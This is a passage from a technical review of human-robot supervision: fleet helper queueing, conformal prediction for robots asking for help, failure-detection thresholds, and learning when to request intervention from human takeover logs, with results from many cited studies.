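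The formulas did less well in a later experiment. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze that "blew up" after eight minutes. The number of objects fetched levelled off at six robots, but people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The researchers therefore put the real fan-out at between four and six. None of four published methods predicted this consistently. The simple formula gave higher estimates when its measurements came from sessions with more robots, and the version with waiting time gave steadier estimates that were too low.

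The simple formula failed because neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots redirected them whenever they seemed to behave oddly. With eight robots, the same people left each one alone until it reached its goal. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the operator is, so a designer can't measure it with a small team and assume it will hold for a large one. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew.

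If people choose badly which robot to attend to, software could choose for them. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in a simulated search for disaster victims. In their first experiment, 30 people supervised six robots with no alarms, with alarms for every faulty robot, or with one alarm at a time in order of arrival. All the faults were equally hard to fix, so the order should not have mattered. But people's delays in turning to a robot with a victim in view came to 1,548 seconds when they saw one alarm at a time, compared with 1,303 when they saw every alarm. The delays with one alarm at a time were almost as long as those with no alarms, which came to 1,559 seconds.

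The second experiment had eight robots and faults of differing difficulty. Queueing theory proves that doing the quickest repair first gets the most jobs done, so showing people that repair first should have given the best results. People fixed 17 faults that way, 15.7 in order of arrival and 17.8 when they chose for themselves. The predicted advantage of the optimal order did not appear, although the difference between 17 and 17.8 was not statistically significant and the people who chose for themselves missed more victims. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people sent to a robot they did not choose have to work out its situation from scratch, or that they resist a queue that conflicts with their own plans.

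### How a threshold produces a queue

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless vehicles, 25 remote helpers spend 30 seconds on each request. Each helper can answer 120 requests an hour, so together they can answer 3,000. If each vehicle asks for help once an hour, the helpers are busy a third of the time.

Now suppose the designer has the vehicles ask for help whenever their confidence is below 95 percent instead of 90, and each vehicle sends four requests an hour. Demand is then 4,000 requests an hour against a capacity of 3,000. After half an hour, 500 requests are waiting. The helpers clear 50 a minute, so a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. This delay builds up even though the helpers answer as quickly as before and each extra question, considered alone, may have been worth asking.

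In this calculation, a vehicle can send new requests while an old one is waiting. If each vehicle instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue levels off because stopped vehicles send no new requests. At any moment, about 250 vehicles, a quarter of the fleet, are then stopped for about five minutes each, even though the helpers appear fully productive.

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one helper can look after, also falls too low when requests become frequent. It is 120 if each vehicle makes one request an hour but only 30 if each makes four, and this fleet has 40 vehicles per helper.

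Queues also form when helpers are below full capacity, because requests bunch together by chance. Under standard assumptions about random arrivals and varying answer times, if each helper serves a separate group of vehicles and is busy 90 percent of the time, vehicles wait an average of 4.5 minutes. If the 25 helpers share one queue at the same workload, the average wait is about six seconds, since someone is often free. This is a strong argument for pooling helpers, but it depends on requests being independent.

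### Requests with a common cause

Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 600 of the 1,000 vehicles request help within a minute. The last vehicle waits about 12 minutes, although the 600 requests use less than 1 percent of the helpers' capacity for the day. Pooling doesn't help much because every helper is busy at once. A power cut in San Francisco caused a similar backlog among robotaxis, and fog, a software fault or a road closure could cause one too.

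Average workload figures hide this risk. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, measured how much time one robot needed human help on four tasks, then scaled the results to ten robots without running ten together. It estimated that a shared operator would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, but cautioned that such averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long robots might wait.

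A threshold tuned for one robot is therefore wrong for a fleet. In the earlier example, C = 100 and c = 2 gave a threshold of a 5 percent chance of error. In a busy fleet, c should also include the delay that a request imposes on every vehicle behind it. If that raises c to 12, the threshold becomes 15 percent. For an error with C = 10,000, the same change raises the threshold only from 3.02 to 3.12 percent. Raising the threshold as the queue grows therefore cuts questions about minor errors first, while still letting robots ask about serious ones.

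With a moving threshold, vehicles would act alone more often just when something unusual was happening and their estimates of their own error might be least accurate. The fleet would also need a safe way for vehicles to wait.

### Ranking the requests

Another approach is to rank the robots and send people to the one at the top. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, learned the ranking from the operator's own choices. An operator managed four robots, few enough to watch properly, while software recorded which one the operator chose to control. A neural network then learned to give each robot a score, on the assumption that

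probability of choosing robot i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

With 12 robots, the software calculated a score for each and switched the operator to the robot with the highest. The formula treats each choice as a comparison between robots. A simpler classifier would learn that an unchosen robot needed no help, even though another robot may have needed it more. In tests with a simulated operator in a video game, the comparison method picked the robot with the highest true score for that operator 79 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the classifier.

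Twelve people then tried it, and their teams did significantly better when the software chose. They also rated guiding the robots as easier with the software (4.5 out of 7) than without it (2.9). The hardware demonstration involved only one of the researchers driving up to three small robots.

This seems to contradict Lewis and colleagues, whose operators gained little from being told where to go. The results may differ because Swamy and colleagues compared assisted operators with operators who had to watch 12 robots without alarms. Lewis and colleagues also found that alarms were better than no help. Neither experiment compared a ranking learned from the operator with a full list of alarms.

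Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended ranking to several people and to robots that learn from the help they get. Their measure, return on human effort, is roughly the fleet's successes divided by human time spent, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. Their best method puts stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. At the start it leaves stuck robots where they are, because people's time is better spent demonstrating the task to a fleet that is still bad at it. Each person must stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.

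With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the supervisors were also software, with perfect awareness of every robot and no switching delay, so the test left out the human limits that mattered so much in earlier experiments. With four real robot arms and two people, the method still performed best, but by a small margin. One reason for the small margin was that people pick freely among equally good actions. Robots trained on those choices become uncertain when several actions would work equally well, and ask for help they don't need.

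Recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) drops the assumption that all helpers are alike and assigns each robot failure to a person based on their abilities, past success at recoveries and current workload. In a user study with simulated failures, the workload was balanced between people near the robot and people far away. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses short status messages from vehicles to identify which are likely to need a remote operator, and explains the situation to the operator.

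Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, challenge the idea of scoring each robot separately. They study software agents that share one person and can search for missing information, ask the person for it, or do other work. An agent with plenty of other work may benefit from asking early, since the answer can arrive while it is busy. They prove that no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others waiting.

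Their alternative calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person. Across 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the best possible, and 18 to 31 percent below that of three standard rules for when to ask. In this model, the person always answers correctly and the software knows how likely each search is to succeed. Neither condition is guaranteed when people help robots remotely, but the objection to separate scores still applies.

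### The case for spare capacity

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, argue against giving each person as many robots as the fan-out formula allows. In their experiment, 48 people searched for simulated bombs and mines, either alone or in pairs. People in pairs controlled over 35 percent fewer robots each than people working alone. In the harder version of the task, they also answered 42 percent more questions from a "commander" and reported 27 percent less time pressure. The pairs did not find significantly fewer bombs per person, though they shared a fixed number of bombs and buildings, which limited how much they could gain from the extra attention.

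The researchers used a simulation to test how much spare attention could improve performance without that limit. Each robot needed attention a tenth of the time, which gives a fan-out of ten. Total performance was highest when half the operator's capacity was free, so five robots together did more than ten. An operator with ten robots gets back to each one only when its performance has fallen to the minimum, while an operator with five can return sooner and keep them all working well. The result held whether the simulated operator used most of the free time or only a little of it.

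The 50 percent figure isn't a staffing rule, because it depends on the model's assumptions, particularly that each robot's performance declines steadily from the moment the operator leaves. A delivery vehicle that drives perfectly for an hour and then stops at a roadblock would gain nothing from a visit before it stopped.

For such vehicles, the better argument for spare capacity is that it clears the queue faster. After the power cut, helpers who are normally busy a third of the time can handle 2,000 extra requests an hour, so they clear the 600 in 18 minutes. Helpers who are normally busy 90 percent of the time can handle only 300 extra an hour, so they need two hours. The drawback is that the fleet operator pays people to be idle for much of the day, and people with little to do may be slow to notice when a vehicle needs them.

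## Robot tests of asking when uncertain or likely to fail

To apply the expected-cost rule, a real robot must estimate its chance of error from camera images, instructions in ordinary language and the inner workings of a neural network. The statistics are simplest when the robot picks from a short list of plans.

### Choosing from a list of plans

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that makes a robot ask for help when it is unsure what to do. For example, a person might tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A large language model, the kind of text-predicting network behind chatbots, receives a written description of the scene and proposes four next steps. The software labels these A to D and adds an option E for anything not on the list. The model then chooses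 which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that step.

These probabilities are unreliable on their own. A calibrated model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but language models are often confident when wrong. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from the model's record on cases with known answers.

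Suppose the designers have 19 such calibration cases and want the robot to be wrong at most 10 percent of the time.

1. For each case, they compute a score, which is one minus the confidence the model gave to the correct option.
2. They sort the 19 scores and take the 18th smallest, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Say it is 0.85.
3. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.
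4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the robot's confidences in its four options are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, two options remain, so it asks for help. It acts without asking if they are 0.88, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are sorted. The new score therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the threshold score, in which case the correct option stays on the list.

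This argument holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model leaves longer lists of options and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards options D and E, the plans were still right 87 percent of the time, but the robot asked for help in 86 percent of cases, up from 67 percent.

Nineteen cases would be too few in practice, because the 10 percent error rate is an average over possible calibration sets. About one in twelve sets of that size gives a threshold that drops the correct option more than 20 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold for 99 percent of calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step, so that the error target covers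 the whole task.

The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. A mobile robot in an office kitchen put things away, threw them out or dealt with the two bowls. The comparison rule adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a set level. The researchers chose that level so that both methods would produce equally good plans.

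| Test and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Decisions with a help request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Comparison rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Comparison rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with 14 percentage points fewer requests than the comparison rule in both tests. The robot still needed help at least once in 92 percent of the food-sorting trials, so a person had to be available nearly all the time. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

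### What the guarantee leaves out

In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the written description of the scene is correct and that the robot can physically do what it plans. Like the Electric Elves meeting model, it also assumes that the person always chooses correctly.

Even for plans, the guarantee is an average, so someone who gives an unclear instruction can't conclude that the robot has a 90 percent chance of getting it right. Suppose four in five instructions are clear, and the correct option stays on the list for 99 percent of them. The average would still be 90 percent if the correct option were missing for nearly half of the unclear instructions.

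The guarantee also counts all errors equally. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same toward the allowed 10 percent as putting a toy doughnut in the wrong place, although the expected-cost rule would treat them very differently. Designers could calibrate dangerous instructions separately, with a stricter target, if they had enough examples of them.

If conditions change, the argument about ranks no longer applies, because the new case doesn't come from the same source as the old ones. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, proposes a remedy for robots that plan their motion around other moving things. The robot measures some feature of its surroundings, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic data for that density. The software then calibrates on the synthetic data, adding a margin to allow for the generative model's errors. This should help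 with changes the designers thought to measure, but it may not help with others, such as a new kind of obstacle.

Other work tries to improve the planner, because a model whose confidences are closer to the true probabilities can give shorter lists for the same error target. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps KnowNo's calibration procedure and fine-tunes the language model to work with it.

### Asking during a movement

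Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into motion. When such a robot closes its gripper, it has no list of four options to choose from. The model's errors tend to build up gradually, as when an arm drifts a little further from a handle with each movement.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) applied conformal prediction to one of these models, π0-FAST, which produces motion as a string of tokens, much as a language model produces text. An arm in a toy kitchen lifted vegetables and moved a pot. The researchers set a threshold on the model's uncertainty that was meant to miss at most 20 percent of the steps where the robot needed help. The threshold caught 82 percent of those steps, but a robot that asked constantly would also catch most of them, and only 32 percent of this robot's requests were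 necessary.

A small classifier did far better by following how uncertainty changed from token to token. It caught 78 percent of the steps that needed help, and 80 percent of its requests were necessary. But an expert had to label every step of its training data. When the classifier learned only from whether whole runs had succeeded, it caught 19 percent of those steps.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) had earlier introduced two triggers for asking for help, designed for robots that learn by imitating people. The first is novelty. The software trains several versions of the robot's controller on different samples of the demonstrations, and treats a situation as more novel the more their proposed actions disagree. The second is risk, calculated as one minus the estimated chance of reaching the goal. It is meant to catch familiar but delicate moments, such as fitting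 a ring over a peg.

The software sets its thresholds for novelty and risk according to how often the supervisor will accept requests. If the limit is 1 percent of time steps, it sets each threshold at the level that only the top 1 percent of past situations exceeded. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 percent of steps and risk at 0.79 percent, for a total of nearly twice the limit.

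With help available, the robot completed all 20 test runs. It completed 12 when the researchers removed the novelty trigger and 18 when they removed the risk trigger. A real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs completed all 15 runs, with an average of 0.4 interventions per run.

Ten people also supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and people found 33 pairs of cards. With the next best robot-gated method, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and people found 21 pairs. When people had to watch the robots and decide when to step in, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks, but nobody had time to play the card game.

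The budget sets how often the robot asks, regardless of whether asking is worthwhile. With a budget of 1 percent, even a nearly perfect robot would ask for help in its riskiest 1 percent of situations.

### Failure detectors

Many recent systems compute a failure score at each moment of a run and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. SAFE, which *SAFECAST* (2026) extends, trains a small network to estimate risk from the numbers inside the vision-language-action model. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) computes two scores and raises an alarm if either is too high.

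Researchers usually set the threshold by recording successful runs and choosing a level that at most, say, 5 percent of them would exceed. *FailureSpot* (2026) varies the threshold over the course of a run, because scores rise and fall even when the robot is doing well. *VLA-FAIL* uses a constant threshold because some of its six real-world tasks vary a lot in length.

Like KnowNo, the detectors use conformal prediction, but KnowNo limits how often the robot goes wrong, while the detectors limit how often they interrupt a run that would have succeeded. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the detectors' guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

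### Comparing the robot with successful runs

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) built a trigger that uses a memory of successful runs. Five times a second, the software finds the stored moments that look most like the present one and compares the robot's next 40 planned actions with the actions stored there. The robot hands control to a person if two checks in a row fail, either because the scene looks unfamiliar or because the plan differs too much from what worked before.

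The software sets each threshold so that 5 percent of the moments in six human demonstrations, which the researchers keep out of training, would fail it. To get control back, the robot has to pass stricter thresholds, which 30 percent of those moments would fail. The gap keeps control from repeatedly switching back and forth between the robot and the operator. The software recalculates all the thresholds each time the robot retrains on the operator's corrections.

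Tang and Zhi tested AutoIntervene on seven main tasks with a pair of real robot arms, including folding a towel and packing a box with a lid. Two rounds of retraining raised the robot's average success rate without help from 31 to 80 percent. The rate reached 69 percent when the operator decided when to take over, and 56 percent when the robot learned from ten extra full demonstrations instead. The operator spent an average of 123 seconds per task in control with AutoIntervene, 180 seconds when deciding alone, and 466 seconds giving the extra demonstrations.

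In a separate test of the trigger, the researchers moved the box by five centimetres so that the robot would fail to grasp the lid. AutoIntervene caught every failure and interrupted none of 10 normal runs. LazyDAgger, an older method based on predicted disagreement with the operator, caught 40 percent of the failures and interrupted 8 of the 10 normal runs. RND-DAgger, an older method based on novelty, caught 80 percent and interrupted 9. The difference is large, but the test covered only one movement in one task, and a system with a 20 percent false-alarm rate would still have about a one-in-nine chance of interrupting none of 10 normal runs.

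### Measuring progress on the task

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, ignore the robot's own network altogether. A separate vision-language model, Robometer, estimates from the camera images how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help in two situations:

- Progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 estimates, by at least 0.05. This happens when the robot drops something.
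- Progress has shown no upward trend over the last 225 estimates. This happens when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

The trigger reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96 percent in four simulated tasks, with settings tuned for each task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left uninterrupted, so a score of 96 percent could mean, for example, missing 4 percent of failures and interrupting 4 percent of successful runs.

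The researchers then chose settings using four simulated tasks and kept the same settings for eight learning tests, including four on a real robot arm. After two rounds of corrections, the real arm's success rate without help rose from 65 to 80 percent at stacking blocks, from 20 to 40 percent at putting a marker in a cup, from 35 to 45 percent at moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, and from 75 to 90 percent at emptying a basket. Each rate comes from only 20 runs, so the improvement in stacking is three more successful runs.

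To account for human effort, Li and colleagues scored each method by dividing its success rate with help by one plus the share of runs in which the expert stepped in. A robot that always succeeds but needs help in half its runs scores 0.67. Reward-DAgger had the highest score in 9 of 12 comparisons with ThriftyDAgger and another method, both of which often interrupted runs that were going well. In the real-robot tests, though, a person judged whether an expert could still have rescued the run, and runs judged rescuable counted as successes.

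The drawback is that a stuck robot may repeat the same failed grasp for several seconds before the trigger fires. This delay doesn't matter much when the robot is picking up a block, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to high-risk work or to failures that are hard to reverse.

### Confident errors

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and finds a general trade-off. Signals from inside the robot's own network are the easiest and quickest to get, but they are only indirectly related to success at the task, which is why uncertainty triggers miss errors the robot makes confidently. Human judgement is much closer to what people want from the robot, but it is much harder to get.

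Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, measured how far a model's confidence can be from its accuracy. They showed a vision-language model first-person kitchen videos and had it predict what the person would do next. It was right about 16 percent of the time on one set of videos and 3 percent on the other. For single answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 25 percentage points. Combining five answers raised the gap to between 60 and 70 points, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer and the agreement then looks like confidence.

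How answers were combined also affected whether a robot would ask. In one example, with the same threshold, one method left three candidate actions, including the right one, while another left only a wrong one. A robot that asks only when several candidates remain would have asked under the first method and taken the wrong action without asking under the second. The study used no real robot and only one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so larger models may do better.

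Several groups have tried to make robots' confidence more accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the model the same instruction in several wordings and averages its confidence, which consistently reduced calibration error. It also corrects each dimension of the robot's action separately, since a model may be overconfident about some and underconfident about others. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how closely a situation matches successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to turn the score into a probability. *CalVLA* (2026) trains the network that moves the robot to produce confidence that reflects task outcomes, without a separate detector. Because this training changes the network, the paper concludes that confidence and performance have to be tested together.

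Better calibration does not necessarily catch more errors. Suppose a robot is 95 percent confident in a wrong grasp and 90 percent confident in a right one. If a correction lowers both numbers but keeps their order, any threshold that flags the wrong grasp will also flag the right one. To flag only the wrong grasp, the robot needs new information that reverses the order.

AutoIntervene and Reward-DAgger check what has happened in the world. Tang and Zhi lowered an object so that it looked much the same to the cameras, but the gripper missed it and the robot kept trying to grasp it. Their software tracks progress through the matching stored runs and, much like a timeout, hands over to a person when all of them have ended but the robot is still grasping. It caught every failure in 10 runs, while a version without this check caught 30 percent.

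### Thresholds that do not carry over

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calibrated several detectors for simulated robot arms to interrupt 5 percent of successful runs, then measured their false-alarm rates on new runs. A simple detector that measured how long the gripper had been nearly still interrupted about 7 percent of successful runs. A SAFE-style detector, tested on tasks it had not seen, interrupted 26.5 percent. At that rate, a fleet staffed for 5 percent would face more than five times as many false alarms as planned.

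Identifying the type of failure is also hard on unfamiliar tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a detector on a real robot identified the correct type 54 to 57 percent of the time for tasks it had seen, but 13 to 22 percent of the time for unseen tasks. Random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time. A help request based on a wrong classification could send the helper looking for the wrong problem.

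The most direct remedy is to recalibrate for every task and every new version of the robot, as AutoIntervene does. Collecting six demonstrations per task is practical in a laboratory, but a household robot might have hundreds of tasks. *SAFECAST* instead includes deliberately altered cases in training and calibration, to prepare the detector for changes in images and instructions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the same threshold on altered tasks and measures how well it works, since the conformal guarantee no longer applies there.

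Li and colleagues tested most directly whether settings tuned on some tasks work on others. When they tuned Reward-DAgger on one simulated task and used the same settings on three others, average balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 8 percentage points, and in the worst cases alarms came 22 to 53 percent later. When they tuned on three tasks together and used the settings on a fourth, the best choices lost no accuracy on average and delayed alarms by about 7 percent. Some individual results were worse than the averages; one group of settings tuned on three tasks lost 11 points on another task.

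Karli and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled steps from the real arm. On a simulated robot with different tasks, it worked nearly as well as a classifier trained in that simulator. But when they rearranged the toy kitchen and added unfamiliar objects, every method they tested got worse. The conformal threshold still flagged most of the steps where the robot needed help, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was close to chance.

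### When an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested whether acting on alarms helps. They saved the state of the simulation at points throughout 1,562 runs and restarted from those points 128,340 times, to compare a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, backs off and tries again, with letting it continue. They separately calculated what would happen if every alarm led to a reset and a fresh attempt.

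In the cost model, a reset counts as 1 unit and the time for a typical successful run as 0.1. With the stillness detector, stopping a run that will fail saves about 0.09 units, while a needless reset adds about 1.24, including the new attempt. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones. Only 14 percent of runs failed, so to break even the detector could interrupt no more than 1 percent of successful runs. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would break even only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2 to 3.3 percent.

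In the two main tests, none of the detectors clearly did better than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise penalties, five of the eight combinations of detector and response raised no alarms on new runs. Alarms were worthwhile in some tests with a deliberately weakened robot, and they reduced penalties most when it failed in 34 percent of runs.

Standard accuracy measures did not reveal the problem. Every failed run in these simulations ended at the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly. That score would be useless as a trigger because it could identify a failure only once the run was over.

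Many real alarms also came too late. Of 66 failed runs in one of the main tests, only 14 contained a moment when the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding by carrying on. Adding the scripted recovery raised this to 34. In runs where the robot could have succeeded by carrying on, every detector raised most of its alarms after the last such moment. In some tests, alarms raised at random times were also late in about 73 percent of cases, because the chance to recover often disappeared early.

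These results don't settle whether a robot should call a person, because the simulations included no human helpers. Having a person glance at a camera picture and dismiss a false alarm costs far less than a reset. Even without people, sending the same alarms to the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13.

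## Robot tests of learning when to ask from past human takeovers

With triggers based on uncertainty or progress, the designer decides which signals matter. A robot could instead learn this from its supervisors. Its software can record the situation each time a supervisor takes over, and these records are evidence of when people think the robot needs help. If the robot learned to ask at those moments, nobody would have to watch it between requests.

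### What a takeover log contains

A basic takeover log records, for each fraction of a second, the robot's sensor readings, the action that followed, and whether the robot or the person chose it. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend also recording what prompted the takeover, what the robot had proposed to do, how control returned to the robot, and how the task turned out.

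A robot can use a person's corrections to learn how to act, and the timing of the person's takeovers to learn when to ask. Learning how to act is easier because a correction gives the robot a specific movement to copy, while the time of a takeover shows only that the person had become unhappy with something by then.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used a log for both purposes. The car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. An older method, DAgger, made a weighted random choice at every moment between following the person and following the car's own software. People steer badly when a car obeys only some of their inputs, so in HG-DAgger the driver took full control by turning the wheel and kept it until pressing a button to hand it back. After some initial demonstrations, the car learned only from what the driver did during these takeovers.

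The software measured the car's uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed, as ThriftyDAgger later did. It logged the uncertainty at every takeover and set a threshold at the average for the last quarter of takeovers, when the car's skills were closest to their final level. In simulation, the trained car had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above this threshold as when it started below it. In a short test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the car had no collisions and never left the road, while a version trained without corrections had one collision and left the road six times.

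Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to assess the trained car and left its use as a trigger for asking to future work. It would make a poor trigger because it is an average of the logged doubts. If those doubts were spread evenly around it, the car would fail to ask in about half of the situations in which the driver had stepped in.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system for robot arms that also uses the moments before a takeover. Sirius sorts a log into four classes: human demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, human takeovers, and the 15 robot actions before each takeover. Those 15 actions lasted about two seconds, roughly the time the operator needed to react to a mistake. In training, takeovers get half the total weight, however rare they are, and the 15 actions before them get none. If takeovers make up 5 percent of the log,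 each action in a takeover counts ten times as much as it otherwise would.

Liu and colleagues report a 27 percent improvement over earlier methods in the robot's unaided success rate on two real tasks, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. In simulation, the robot learned at least as well from the 500 runs with the most human intervention as from the full log, which held over 3,000 runs for one task.

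Sirius learned how to act but not when to ask for help, so its operator had to watch constantly. *ARMADA* (2025) added automatic failure detection. Over two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA had more room to improve because it needed more help in the first round. A falling rate does not necessarily mean the robot has improved because, as Gao and colleagues point out, people can also intervene less by withholding help that the robot needs. Wan and colleagues describe Sirius-Fleet, a later version of Sirius for robot fleets. It uses a learned model of upcoming camera images to predict failures, and relaxes its thresholds as the robots improve.

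### Learning the person's rule for stepping in

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tried to learn the rule people follow in deciding when to take over. Their method, AIM, starts with one or two runs in which a person watches and intervenes. A neural network then learns to score any action in any situation, with a target of −1 for the person's action and +1 for the robot's action if the two differed by more than a set amount. A high score means that the person would probably step in.

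The software also passes scores back from later moments to earlier ones, so a situation that tends to lead to trouble gets a high score before anything has gone wrong. The robot asks for help when the score of its next action exceeds a threshold, and takes back control when its intended action is close enough to the person's.

Learning from past takeovers should catch errors that uncertainty triggers miss because the robot is confident. In one simulated drive, the car ahead suddenly turned right. The expert wanted to intervene, but the car's uncertainty stayed below the threshold for requesting help. On another drive, the uncertainty trigger made the car ask for help on a curve it could already handle.

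Each method that asked for help could use 2,000 steps of expert control in training. The car trained with AIM then completed 82 percent of its test drives alone, compared with 58 percent for ThriftyDAgger, which asks when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. The expert itself completed 84 percent. When the researchers stopped the software from passing scores back to earlier moments, AIM's success rate fell to 57 percent.

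Cai and colleagues report that the robot asks less as it improves, which is slightly puzzling. The threshold for asking is the 95th percentile of scores across the situations the robot has handled alone, so if all the scores fall, the threshold falls too. The robot should therefore keep starting requests in roughly 5 percent of situations even after it has mastered the task. Perhaps the takeovers become shorter because the robot's intended action soon matches the expert's.

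A bigger problem is that no people took part. The expert was a neural network, and in the opening runs it intervened whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than a set amount, which is the rule AIM assumes. The experiment therefore shows that AIM can recover this rule from the log of a program that follows it, but does not test whether people follow it.

### Giving the timing to a learned agent

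Other researchers have tried to automate the help as well as the request for it. *UniIntervene* (2026) detects when a robot has stopped making progress and steers it towards a promising situation from past interventions. Because the system is trained in advance, its estimate of when the robot needs help can go out of date as the robot improves.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, let the timing of interventions change during training. The robot learns its task by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favouring those that lead to reward. A separate learned agent repeatedly chooses who controls the arm next:

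- the robot's own learned controller
- a correction program that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration
- a task program that combines ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper and grasping again, using the estimated positions of objects

The agent estimates the long-term value of each choice from the task reward, with a penalty for using either program and for letting any controller run for long. A person can still take over for safety, but the agent doesn't choose when.

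An agent like this could come to rely on the two programs and never discover that the robot no longer needs them. The software therefore reserves periods in which the robot has to work alone. The robot passes a period if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period, and straying or a safety problem shortens it.

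On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the robot's average success rate after training was 89.7 percent, six percentage points above the best alternative. People controlled the arm for 0.77 percent of training steps, compared with 54 percent under HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator watches and corrects the robot. On a task that involved moving a ring, the robot's success rate rose from zero to 88 percent while its share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent.

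The human share is so low because the two programs did most of the helping. Across the tasks, the robot had help for 56 percent of its training steps, nearly all of it automated. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. The method therefore suits tasks for which someone can already supply a program that often works. The 0.77 percent counts only the time a person was in control, and someone still had to be ready to step in. The experiments don't show how much the solo periods contributed, because every version with the agent included them.

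### Predicting whether help would help

AIM and UniIntervene++ both treat the quality of help as known, but a person who doesn't understand why a robot is stuck may give it useless advice. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to ask only when help is likely to be useful. Their robot explores unfamiliar places by itself, and a remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on its map.

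Jiang and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns from a fixed record of past choices and their results, without trying anything out. This spares people from thousands of badly timed requests during training. But the software can overrate choices that are rare in the record, so the team used a version that lowers its estimates for such choices.

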